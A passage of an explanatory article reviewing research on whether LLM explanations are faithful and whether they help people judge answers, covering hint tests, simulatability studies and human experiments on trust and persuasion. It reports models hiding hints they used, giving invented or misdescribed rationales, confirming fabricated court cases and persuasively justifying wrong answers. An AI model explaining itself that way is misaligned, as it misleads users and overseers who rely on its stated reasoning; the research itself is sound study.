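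The rates for traces probably overstate how often ordinary users who read only the final answer would learn about the hint. Using a rough keyword search, Young found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers that followed them. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers.

### What a missing hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that every explanation has to leave something out. A model performs too many operations at once for a few paragraphs of English to list, so a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false.

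To test this, they took traces that had failed the hint test, all from small open-weight models, and replaced each one with three dots. If the answer then changed, the written steps had contributed to it. The answer changed for more than 20% of the traces in many settings, and for 60% in one. They also found that a hint could influence the answer through the written steps, even when the steps never mentioned it. This is evidence that some of these traces helped produce the answers, but it doesn't help a reader discover that the model had been given a hint, such as a professor's opinion.

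In their other experiment, each model attempted the same question many times. With 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once in close to 90% of cases. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly increased mentions of hints in metadata or black squares. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that models often omit the professor because they are compressing their reasoning. But a model that mentions the hint in only one attempt out of ten would mention it at least once in 16 independent attempts about 81% of the time. Most people read one explanation, so the one-in-ten figure is the one that matters to them. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests might overstate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

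Researchers also disagree about whether the test still works on newer models. If a model ignores the hints, the test can't show whether it would have mentioned them if it had used them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the test relies on a weakness that disappears as models improve. It quotes the document Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company wrote that it had no viable dedicated tests of faithfulness.

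So far, models' tendency to follow hints has weakened but not disappeared. The open-weight models in Young's study switched to the hinted answer, which was always wrong, in 20–45% of runs on average. Newer Claude models also follow hints, but less often than older ones did, especially when the hint is wrong. A bigger obstacle to testing explanations this way may be that outsiders see only a summary of many new models' traces, so the trace might mention a hint that the summary leaves out.

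METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks the test is too strict. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) recommends treating a trace as the model's scratchpad rather than its account of its reasoning. A hint like "the answer is A" requires no work, so a model can use it without writing anything down. METR therefore gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, and clues that were often harder to decipher than such a hint. When a model needed its trace to decipher a clue, it almost always either wrote out the main steps or mentioned the clue.

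METR uses an invented example to show how a trace can be dishonest and still informative. A model given the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2" writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 to 16 and answers 23. The dream is made up, but the arithmetic shows that the model used the clue. With real traces, METR found that another model could usually tell whether a clue had been used, even if the trace never mentioned it.

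This is more useful to developers who read full traces to catch cheating than to someone asking a chatbot about a lease. The influences that should worry that person include an opinion they let slip in the question. A model can usually use such influences as easily as "the answer is A", and the person may never see the trace.

### Can a model know why it answered?

Sarkar's objection to self-explanations applies however often models mention hints. A real explanation of how a model reached its answer would have to draw on facts about that process, such as the internal values or training texts involved. The model cannot report those facts if it has no access to them while it writes the explanation. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't help, because the explanation still has no special source of information. Sarkar concludes that such explanations are "outputs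 like any other".

This matters when people treat an explanation as independent support for an answer. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real.

In an example given by Barez and colleagues, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined a calculation with something like a lookup table, which holds rough results for sums such as a number near 36 plus a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Most textbooks explain addition that way, so we would expect the same explanation from a writer who knew the textbooks but couldn't see the calculation.

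Sarkar's argument depends on whether a model has any usable information about its own decisions, which experiments can investigate. If Sarkar is right, a model's explanation of its own answer should reveal no more about its behaviour than another model's explanation of that answer.

### Predicting the next answer

Suppose a model answers that a patient in her forties does not have heart disease, and an observer has to guess its answer for an otherwise identical patient in her sixties. Without an explanation, the observer will probably guess the same answer. If the model had explained that it relied on the first patient's relative youth, the observer might guess that it would now answer yes, and the explanation has helped if that guess is right. Researchers use the term counterfactual simulatability for how well people or other models can make such predictions from an explanation.

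Mayne and colleagues measured this for 18 models with 7,000 pairs of questions, which they drew from existing data on health, business and ethics. The two cases in a pair usually differed in only one or two details. Five LLMs acted as observers and predicted each answer once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

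If observers predict 70% of answers correctly without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%, meaning the explanations removed 30% of the observers' mistakes. The improvement is divided by the original error rate because an observer who is already right 95% of the time has little room to improve. A gain of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they made the predictions less accurate.

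Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%, which raised accuracy by about 4 to 11 percentage points. The average gain was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. No explanation could have achieved a gain of 100%, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. But this randomness accounted for less than half of the shortfall in the two models that Mayne and colleagues checked.

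Depending on the model, about 6–15% of explanations left all five observers with the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on, and explained that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

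They then tested Sarkar's argument by replacing each explanation with one by a model from a different family (such as GPT-5 or Claude 4.5) that had given the same answer. The gain was larger with models' own explanations in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, for instance, it was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. The Gemma 3 models had this advantage without writing reasoning traces, though traces might explain it in reasoning models.

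So self-explanations do contain some information that other models can't supply, which Mayne and colleagues call privileged self-knowledge. Other models' explanations still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The result also doesn't show that a model can look back at how it reached an answer. If training has led a model to give age a lot of weight, it may decide by age and also write about age without either causing the other. Sarkar could accept this explanation of the result, and the distinction doesn't matter to a user who only wants to predict the model's behaviour.

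Mayne and colleagues' observers were all LLMs, but Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with 28 people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Participants saw a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. For example, the first question might be whether all birds fly, and the second whether some birds do. Explanations raised participants' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalized gain of about 5%. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

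A two-point gain in accuracy is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, so it could easily be chance. Participants' confidence rose much more than their accuracy, so they became worse calibrated.

Hong and Roth also used LLMs as observers, and explanations improved their accuracy by about 15 points for a strong model and 30 for a weak one. On the questions people also answered, the LLMs' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. Results from LLM observers, including those of Mayne and colleagues, may therefore be weak evidence about human readers.

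The participants' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also covered the new question. One explanation mentioned that some American pupils qualify for free or cheap school lunches, and a participant used this to work out how GPT-4 would answer a question about who is guaranteed lunch. Another participant was misled by an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. They concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and dropped a correct prediction.

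### Faithful accounts and right answers

If a model picks Hohokam and explains that it is deferring to the professor, its explanation is faithful even though its reason is bad. The explanation is still useful because it shows readers that the answer is only as reliable as the professor's opinion.

An explanation that misdescribes how a model reached its answer can still help a reader check that answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one. It didn't add them that way, but its answer, 95, is right, and carrying the one is a good way to check it. But in an example from Barez and colleagues, a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 miscalculates the longest side as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the correction. A careful reader would find the mistake and might reject a correct answer.

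A reader who only wants to know a perimeter can redo the sum without knowing how the model reached its answer. But a model's explanation alone isn't a reliable guide to how it will treat the next patient or job applicant. To test the explanation, a reader can change a detail it presents as decisive, ask again in a new conversation, and see whether the answer changes. Readers should repeat the test a few times, since models sometimes give different answers to the same question.

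## Do explanations help people spot wrong answers?

Most people who read an explanation want to know whether to believe the answer. Long before chatbots, researchers hoped that when a system was wrong, it would give a bad reason and people would notice.

Early experiments seemed to support this, because people made better decisions when a system explained its advice. But in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the systems in these experiments were much better at the tasks than the people were. In one experiment, people trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the help of a system that was right 87.0% of the time. They would have done better by copying every answer, so an explanation that only made people follow the advice more often would also have raised their accuracy.

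Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the system did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people to say whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a guide to the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. Some participants saw only the system's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had influenced the system most. For the LSAT, one of the researchers wrote a sentence or two of explanation or condensed it from the guide.

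On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% with the system's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer and LSAT tasks, they made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the system was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes unaided and had learned to distrust the system.

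Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the two answers the system rated most likely, instead of only the top one. This made people less inclined to follow the system when it was unsure, but no more accurate overall. Someone who rejects the system's answer to an LSAT question still has to find the right one.

These explanations were highlighted words or a couple of human-written sentences. An LLM can work through a whole problem, which gives readers more to check but may also be more convincing. Three experiments published in 2026 tested how such explanations affect the people who read them.

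### Exam answers that readers could not check

In the entrance exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, 125 people judged DeepSeek R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Each participant saw the answers either alone or with R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided post-hoc explanation, or a two-sided one. Four of the eight questions were the same for everyone, which limited the chance that one group would get easier questions.

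| Shown with the answer | Correct acceptance | Wrong acceptance | Gap (points) | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 | 60.4% | 40.9% |

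In Palod and colleagues' study, every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, and traces widened it as much as two-sided explanations did. People who read traces accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often than people who saw answers alone, and accepted wrong answers almost exactly as often. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

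They also write that only two-sided explanations led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but summaries did both too. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation.

Compared with traces, two-sided explanations lowered acceptance of both right and wrong answers by about seven points. Readers were more cautious, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Caution helps when many answers are wrong, but if nine in ten were right and these acceptance rates stayed the same, readers of two-sided explanations would judge only 66% of the answers correctly, compared with 72% for readers of traces.

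Two-sided explanations look better than answers alone. People who read arguments for and against accepted 57.3% of the answers, the same share as people who saw only the answers, but they accepted more of the right ones.

The arguments against an answer were not always informative. For example, R1 correctly answered a question asking for the value of an integral. DeepSeek V3's argument against that answer listed mistakes someone could have made, such as misusing a symmetry rule or forgetting to halve a result, but didn't identify any mistake in the answer. A reader who can't do the integral learns only that the question is easy to get wrong, which is also true of the others.

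One-sided explanations were the only kind with which readers accepted wrong answers more often than when they saw answers alone. The instructions may be part of the reason. Palod and colleagues told V3 to explain why each answer was correct, even though half were wrong. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) found that LLMs given this task can make wrong answers look right, often by reframing the question or selecting details that support the answer. A user gives a chatbot a similar task by asking it to justify a wrong answer it has just given.

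### What 25 people per group can show

With one-sided explanations, people accepted wrong answers 58.0% of the time, up from 54.2%, a difference of only about four judgements in 100. Each acceptance rate in the table comes from 96 or 100 judgements, so it is uncertain by roughly 10 points in either direction. The gap between two rates is uncertain by about 14 points, and the difference between two groups' gaps by about 20.

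Traces and two-sided explanations both beat answers alone by about 15 points on this measure. The true advantage could be anywhere from −5 to 35 points, by a rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent. Pooling all four kinds of explanation gives an advantage of 12 points, with a margin of error of about 15. The study would have needed about 80 people per group, instead of 25, to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points.

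Palod and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between questions. In that model, accuracy was significantly higher with two-sided explanations than with answers alone (p = .032, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if the explanations had no effect). Accuracy did not differ significantly between two-sided explanations and traces (p = .933). In a direct comparison, the advantage of two-sided explanations over answers alone was 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0. Because that interval includes zero, the advantage is statistically significant in the model but not in the direct comparison.

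The model gave stronger evidence that one-sided explanations are worse than two-sided ones. When R1 was wrong, the odds that a participant would accept its answer were 1.7 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with a two-sided one (p = .017). So the experiment gives some reason to ask for both sides instead of only a defence of the answer, but no reason to prefer both sides to a full trace.

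The results also depend on whether participants thought they could solve the problem. The table gives their accuracy, with false trust in brackets.

| Shown with the answer | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it given time" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
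| Reasoning trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

People who knew the answer did best with no explanation, but there were too few such cases to conclude that two-sided explanations led them to abandon correct judgements. An accuracy of 61.5% could be 8 correct judgements out of 13, or 16 out of 26.

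Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations for anyone unsure of their ability to solve the problem. That fits the middle column, where readers given those explanations had the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust. But among people who said they couldn't solve the problem, traces did slightly better on both measures.

Summaries helped the middle group least. In the integral example, the full trace works through the calculation line by line, but GPT-4o-mini's summary names the method and then skips to the result with the words "After performing the necessary calculations". This omission may explain the result, because someone who half remembers how to integrate could have checked the missing lines. It matters because many chatbot users see only a summary.

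### Persuasive explanations

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, ran a larger experiment, with 320 people. Participants read facts about a real person, along with GPT-4o's prediction. Half had to decide whether a student had passed a class, based on facts such as absences and hours of study. The other half had to decide whether an adult earned more than $108,000 a year. GPT-4o was right about two-thirds of the time for the students and nearly three-quarters for the adults.

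Some participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation written by GPT-4o, which was asked to explain its prediction with no style specified, in "a persuasive style", or in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". Each person judged 20 cases and found out after each one whether they had been right.

One of the adults was a 28-year-old manager who worked only 28 hours a week. GPT-4o predicted that she earned more than $108,000, and each explanation used her short hours to support that prediction. The plain explanation suggested that executives often get bonuses and stock options, and the persuasive one suggested a high hourly wage. The propagandist one called her hours a strategic choice by a woman "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

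Marusich and colleagues found that accuracy did not differ significantly between explanation styles, or between any style and GPT-4o's prediction alone (p = .44). They had expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow GPT-4o more often and decide less accurately. People did follow its predictions more often when they saw explanations (p = .03 for the difference between the four conditions), but the effect was largest for the plain style and smallest for the propaganda style. Participants may have found the propaganda unconvincing, and they took much longer to decide after reading it.

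The participants relied on GPT-4o more without becoming more accurate, which might mean that explanations made them less discerning. In an unplanned, exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. About 30% of the people who saw predictions alone or plain explanations were more accurate than GPT-4o, compared with 23% of those who saw the two persuasive styles, but this difference could be due to chance.

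The unchanged accuracy is weak evidence by itself. If a model is right 70% of the time, a person who follows it in five more cases out of 100, picked at random, will get only two more right. An experiment of this size would probably miss such a small gain. Still, the pattern matches what Bansal and colleagues found for beer reviews and the LSAT. Kim and colleagues, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), likewise found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to general knowledge questions.

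### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result. The researchers ran two studies with visual puzzles and one with LSAT questions. Each puzzle shows a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the solver picks which of eight options completes the pattern.

In the first puzzle study, participants answered first, then saw the AI's answer, followed by an explanation. The explanations made them more confident but no more accurate. Participants who were least sure of their own answer adopted the AI's 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those who were most sure.

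In the second puzzle study, one group saw only the AI's answer. The other groups also saw either a written explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the answer, or the probability the AI gave to each option. None of these groups was significantly more accurate than the group that saw the answer alone. The people who saw probabilities had the highest accuracy and most often found the right answer when the AI's was wrong.

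The LSAT results were very different:

| Shown with the model's answer | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% |
| Explanation from human experts | 55.5% |
| Explanation from ChatGPT-5 | 72.5% |

The model answered 60% of the questions correctly, and people who saw only its answers did worse than if they had copied them. Only the group that saw ChatGPT-5's explanations scored higher than the model. When the model was wrong, people in this group still answered correctly 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answers.

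The overall accuracy and recovery rates imply that, when the model was right, participants answered 62.5% of the questions correctly if they saw only its answer and 89% if they also saw the explanation. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from accepting more right answers, and a third from recovering from wrong ones. Even with explanations, people failed to recover from more than half of the model's errors.

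Cohen and colleagues revised the paper in August 2026 and dropped its original title, which referred to a "Persuasion Paradox". In the new, more cautious abstract, they report that no form of help significantly outperformed the answer alone on the puzzles. The paper's best-known comparison, of how often people recovered from errors with different kinds of help, had a p-value of .055, just above the conventional cut-off of .05. That is weak evidence for a paradox, though the difference in LSAT accuracy is large and unlikely to be chance (p < .001).

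The puzzle conditions also differed in ways other than the kind of help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the answers that came with written explanations, while DCNet, a specialised image network, produced those that came with heatmaps and probabilities. The group that saw only answers got five from each system. The researchers selected the puzzles separately for each group to keep the AI's accuracy at 60% in all of them. People may therefore have recovered from more of DCNet's errors because those errors were easier to spot or the puzzles were easier, and not because they saw probabilities.

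In the LSAT study, ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, explanations and probabilities, so that comparison is cleaner. But its win over the experts is less impressive than it sounds. The expert explanations came from the study by Bansal and colleagues, who had shortened the guide's explanations of right answers to at most two sentences. The guide didn't explain the wrong options, so Bansal and colleagues wrote an argument for each one, and these arguments served as the "expert" explanations when the model chose a wrong option.

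Cohen and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5 different instructions and used its text unedited. It had to write one or two sentences on each of the four options, describing the option and how it related to the question. A reader could therefore compare its text on the option it had chosen with its text on the others, which a one-sided explanation doesn't allow.

The probabilities likely failed on the LSAT because ChatGPT-5 was often almost certain of its answer, whether or not it was right. DCNet's probabilities on the puzzles were more spread out and tracked its accuracy more closely. Participants also rated ChatGPT-5's explanations as the clearest and easiest to understand. The best-liked explanations were also the most useful here, unlike in the experiment by Palod and colleagues.

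### Explanations that let readers verify

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the form of an explanation has to match the task. The LSAT consists of written arguments, so a reader can compare an explanation directly with the question. A reader using a written explanation of a visual puzzle has to turn sentences back into shapes and positions while keeping the whole grid in mind. But heatmaps are already visual, and they didn't significantly help either. A heatmap shows which parts of the grid affected the AI's answer, which may not help the reader tell whether the answer was right.

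Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. Given only the answer that the maze has a way out, a person can either trust the system or solve the maze. If the system also draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm that there is a way out but can't rule one out, because a different path might work. The explanation that 91 is 7 times 13 is useful for the same reason, since multiplying factors is easier than finding them.

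Whether an explanation helps people spot a wrong answer depends as much on the question as on the kind of explanation. Fok and Weld compare two systems that explain their answers by highlighting text. One highlights a sentence from a trusted source stating that Einstein was born in Ulm, which settles where he was born. The other highlights the praise at the start of a film review as evidence that the review is positive. This doesn't settle the matter, because the reviewer later calls the film terrible.

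An explanation could also help by exposing a bad reason, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld doubt that this happens often enough to matter. Many wrong answers come with plausible reasons, like the praise in the film review. Even when the reason is obviously bad, the answer may be right, so the reader still has to solve the problem. On this view, faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision.

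To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well when they saw only the AI's answers and its confidence.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations were verifiable after the results were known. They counted the LSAT explanations in the study by Bansal and colleagues as not enabling verification, but ChatGPT-5's explanations later raised accuracy on LSAT questions by 24 points. This result fits their theory if ChatGPT-5's explanations were easier to verify, but nobody measured that. Without an independent measure, it is too easy to call an explanation verifiable because it helped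 readers.

ChatGPT-5's comments on all four LSAT options may have been easier to verify than a one-sided explanation. Fok and Weld describe a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is closest. Drawing the shortest path to one exit doesn't help much, since the other two might be closer. They predict that drawing the shortest paths to all three would help, because a person could compare them. Comments on all four options similarly let readers compare the options, whereas a one-sided explanation is like a single path.

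The other experiments mostly fit this pattern too. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, no explanation could have let people verify GPT-4o's predictions, because two students with the same study habits and absences can get different results. GPT-4o's explanations only restated facts participants already had and interpreted them favourably. So it isn't surprising that people became more willing to follow the predictions but no more accurate.

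The exam questions fall in between. A trace contains steps that a person could check, but only if they know enough mathematics or chemistry. Among participants who thought they might solve a problem given time, accuracy was 14 points higher with traces than with answers alone, but only four points higher with summaries, which leave out many of the steps. Verification can't easily explain why traces and summaries did about equally well among people who said they couldn't solve the problem, but the groups were too small for this to be strong evidence against the theory.

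### The cost of checking

A checkable explanation doesn't help enough if checking it is too much work. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort involved when they choose whether to accept the AI's answer, solve the problem themselves, or check the explanation. Accepting the answer takes no effort but risks being wrong. An explanation reduces overreliance when checking it takes much less effort than solving the problem.

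This could explain many of the earlier failures. In one experiment, an AI estimated the calories in a meal and explained its estimate by listing the ingredients. Guessing the calories in each ingredient and adding them up is about as much work as guessing the total, so the explanation saved people no effort.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find a maze's correct exit with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with explanations as without. On harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, because tracing a path was now much less work than finding one. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it further. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money, so overreliance depended partly on how much effort they chose to make. In the final study,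 participants valued explanations more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

A path through a maze is about as easy to check as an explanation can be, and checking it requires no special knowledge. These studies therefore show that explanations can reduce overreliance under these conditions, but not how often an LLM's explanation of a lease or a diagnosis meets them.

The same reasoning suggests that participants in the exam experiment had little reason to check. They earned 25 cents per correct judgement, so random guessing would earn them 12.5 cents per question on average. Perfect checking would add only another 12.5 cents, and it could mean working through a page of calculus. Someone deciding whether to take two medicines together has far more at stake and might read an explanation much more carefully, but that helps only if they are able to find the error.

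Accepting a wrong answer can be a sensible decision. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI in the one case where it is wrong, the usual definition counts this as overreliance, even though following it was sensible. Fok and Weld would instead judge a person by whether they follow whoever is more likely to be right. By that standard, the model's accuracy in the exam experiment matters a great deal, because it was wrong half the time and deferring to it was no better than guessing.

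Spotting a wrong answer also doesn't supply the right one. In another example from Fok and Weld, Avery can sort 80% of a set of images correctly and Blake can sort 50%. They both get help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let them see whether it is right. They accept its correct answers and do the remaining 90% of the images themselves:

- Avery's accuracy: 10% + 90% × 80% = 82%
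- Blake's accuracy: 10% + 90% × 50% = 55%

Both of them catch every error, but their accuracy differs by 27 points. The experiments are hard to compare partly because Palod and colleagues asked only whether an answer was right, while the LSAT participants had to choose another option if they rejected the model's. Someone who realises that a chatbot has misread their lease also has to find the right answer, usually without four options to choose from.

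## What do readers go by when they cannot check an explanation?

Many people who can't check an explanation go by a feeling that it makes sense. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that this feeling can mislead. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out how each one worked. After trying, people lowered their ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

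People lose the illusion of understanding when they try to explain something, but readers of a chatbot's answer rarely have to. Someone who has read why two medicines are dangerous together may feel they understand the danger without ever having to explain it. That feeling then comes mostly from the text, and several features of a text can produce it whether or not the explanation is right.

### Words that seem to fill a gap

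One feature readers go by is technical vocabulary. Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some of the explanations they used were circular, meaning they only repeated the fact in question. For example, the explanation for why some sweets give off sparks under pressure was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light".

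Participants read explanations of why hard sweets give off light when crushed. Some read a version with extra jargon, which mentioned that "charged leptons collide" and called the light electromagnetic waves. Others read a version in which the jargon replaced plain words. Charged leptons are particles such as electrons, but neither version explains why crushing a sweet would make them collide. In a complete explanation, crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which discharges energy that reappears as visible light.

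The table shows how jargon changed the average ratings, compared with the plain version of the same explanation.

| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Ease of understanding, jargon added | Ease of understanding, jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
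| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Changes of 0.10 or less could be due to chance. Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, and in one version it also made them harder to understand. Readers still found circular explanations with jargon much less satisfying than complete ones.

Cruz and Lombrozo think readers assume that a term they don't understand fills a gap in the explanation. For example, someone who knows no biology can still see that if burning scented candles can cause bladder cancer, something must connect the candles to the bladder. If the explanation adds that the candles change "base excision repair mechanisms", the reader takes this phrase for the missing connection. They can't tell that it leaves most of the question open, because they don't know what it means.

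To test this idea, Cruz and Lombrozo also asked people how many gaps an explanation seemed to have. Jargon made circular explanations seem to have fewer gaps, and this accounted for a little over half of the rise in satisfaction. Jargon also made the writer seem more like an expert, but it did so for circular and complete explanations alike, so perceived expertise can't easily explain why only the circular ones became more satisfying.

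Cruz and Lombrozo also invented technical terms, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis", to rule out the possibility that readers had learned something from the real ones. Readers still found circular explanations with the invented terms more satisfying and less full of gaps, including when they read them as social media posts.

Jargon's effect on ratings shrank when people had to use what they had read. After trying to write their own explanations, participants lowered their ratings of circular explanations with jargon by 0.42 points and slightly raised their ratings of those without it. Asking a follow-up question that only the complete explanation could answer also reduced the effect. In the last experiment, participants who had read jargon but couldn't reproduce it were especially bad at predicting how others would rate the explanations they had written.

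LLMs didn't write these explanations, but they can use technical terms from any subject. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) imagine someone asking a chatbot whether vaccine production is the main cause of climate change. It replies that two processes, lyophilization and chromatography, give off carbon monoxide. Vaccine makers do use both processes, but there is no evidence that these processes produce significant greenhouse gas emissions. A reader who looked up the terms would find that they are real and might trust the explanation more.

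### Why familiar cues stop working

Jargon is not always a bad cue. Its value depends on how much more often it appears in right explanations than in wrong ones:

odds that an explanation with the cue is right = odds without knowing about the cue × (share of right explanations with the cue ÷ share of wrong explanations with it)

Suppose 80% of the explanations a reader comes across are right. If 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones sound professional, then 92% of the professional-sounding ones are right. These invented numbers could describe a time when people wrote all explanations, because someone who didn't know a subject often couldn't imitate an expert. An LLM can write a professional-sounding explanation for any answer. If 90% of its right explanations and 90% of its wrong ones sound professional, a professional-sounding explanation has an 80% chance of being right, the same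 as any other.

Fluent writing is also a better guide to correctness when the writer is human. Programmers in the study by Kabir and colleagues relied on this cue when they sometimes preferred ChatGPT's well-written but incorrect answers. Length is a similar cue, since a person who knows little about a subject usually runs out of things to write sooner than an expert does.

Fluency can't be all that readers go by, though. Replacing plain words with jargon made circular explanations harder to understand but more satisfying, which counts against some psychologists' suspicion that people simply like whatever is easy to process. Readers seem to want an explanation to feel complete as well as easy.

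### A friendly or confident tone

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether a conversational tone makes people believe false information (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Penn State). Their 477 participants thought they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each sent it one question from a list and received a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One false answer was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

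People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a chatty style weakening people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and a human touch. Sundar adds that a reply to someone's exact question seems tailored to them.

Since every answer in the experiment was false, it can't show whether a friendly tone makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The tone might make right answers more credible by the same amount as wrong ones. But a developer can give a chatbot any tone, however accurate the chatbot is, so tone is a poor reason to believe an answer.

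Liao and Sundar also varied whether people could check the answer. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A second group could press a button to see whether evidence supported the answer, a third had to press it before continuing, and a fourth had neither the icon nor the button. The icon alone didn't make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims.

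Nearly half of the people who had a choice pressed the button to check an answer, and the rest didn't, even though checking took only one click. Those who pressed it may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the difference between them and the others probably overstates the button's effect. The compulsory version is a fairer test because people couldn't choose whether to check.

Confidence is a less predictable cue than friendliness. In a 24-person experiment described by Aalborg University, participants found a chatbot more credible when it answered confidently, and more often chose it as their main source of information. But some distrusted it when it seemed too sure of itself, especially if it couldn't support its answers. Others found it honest when it admitted it wasn't sure.

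### Plans, steps and subproblems

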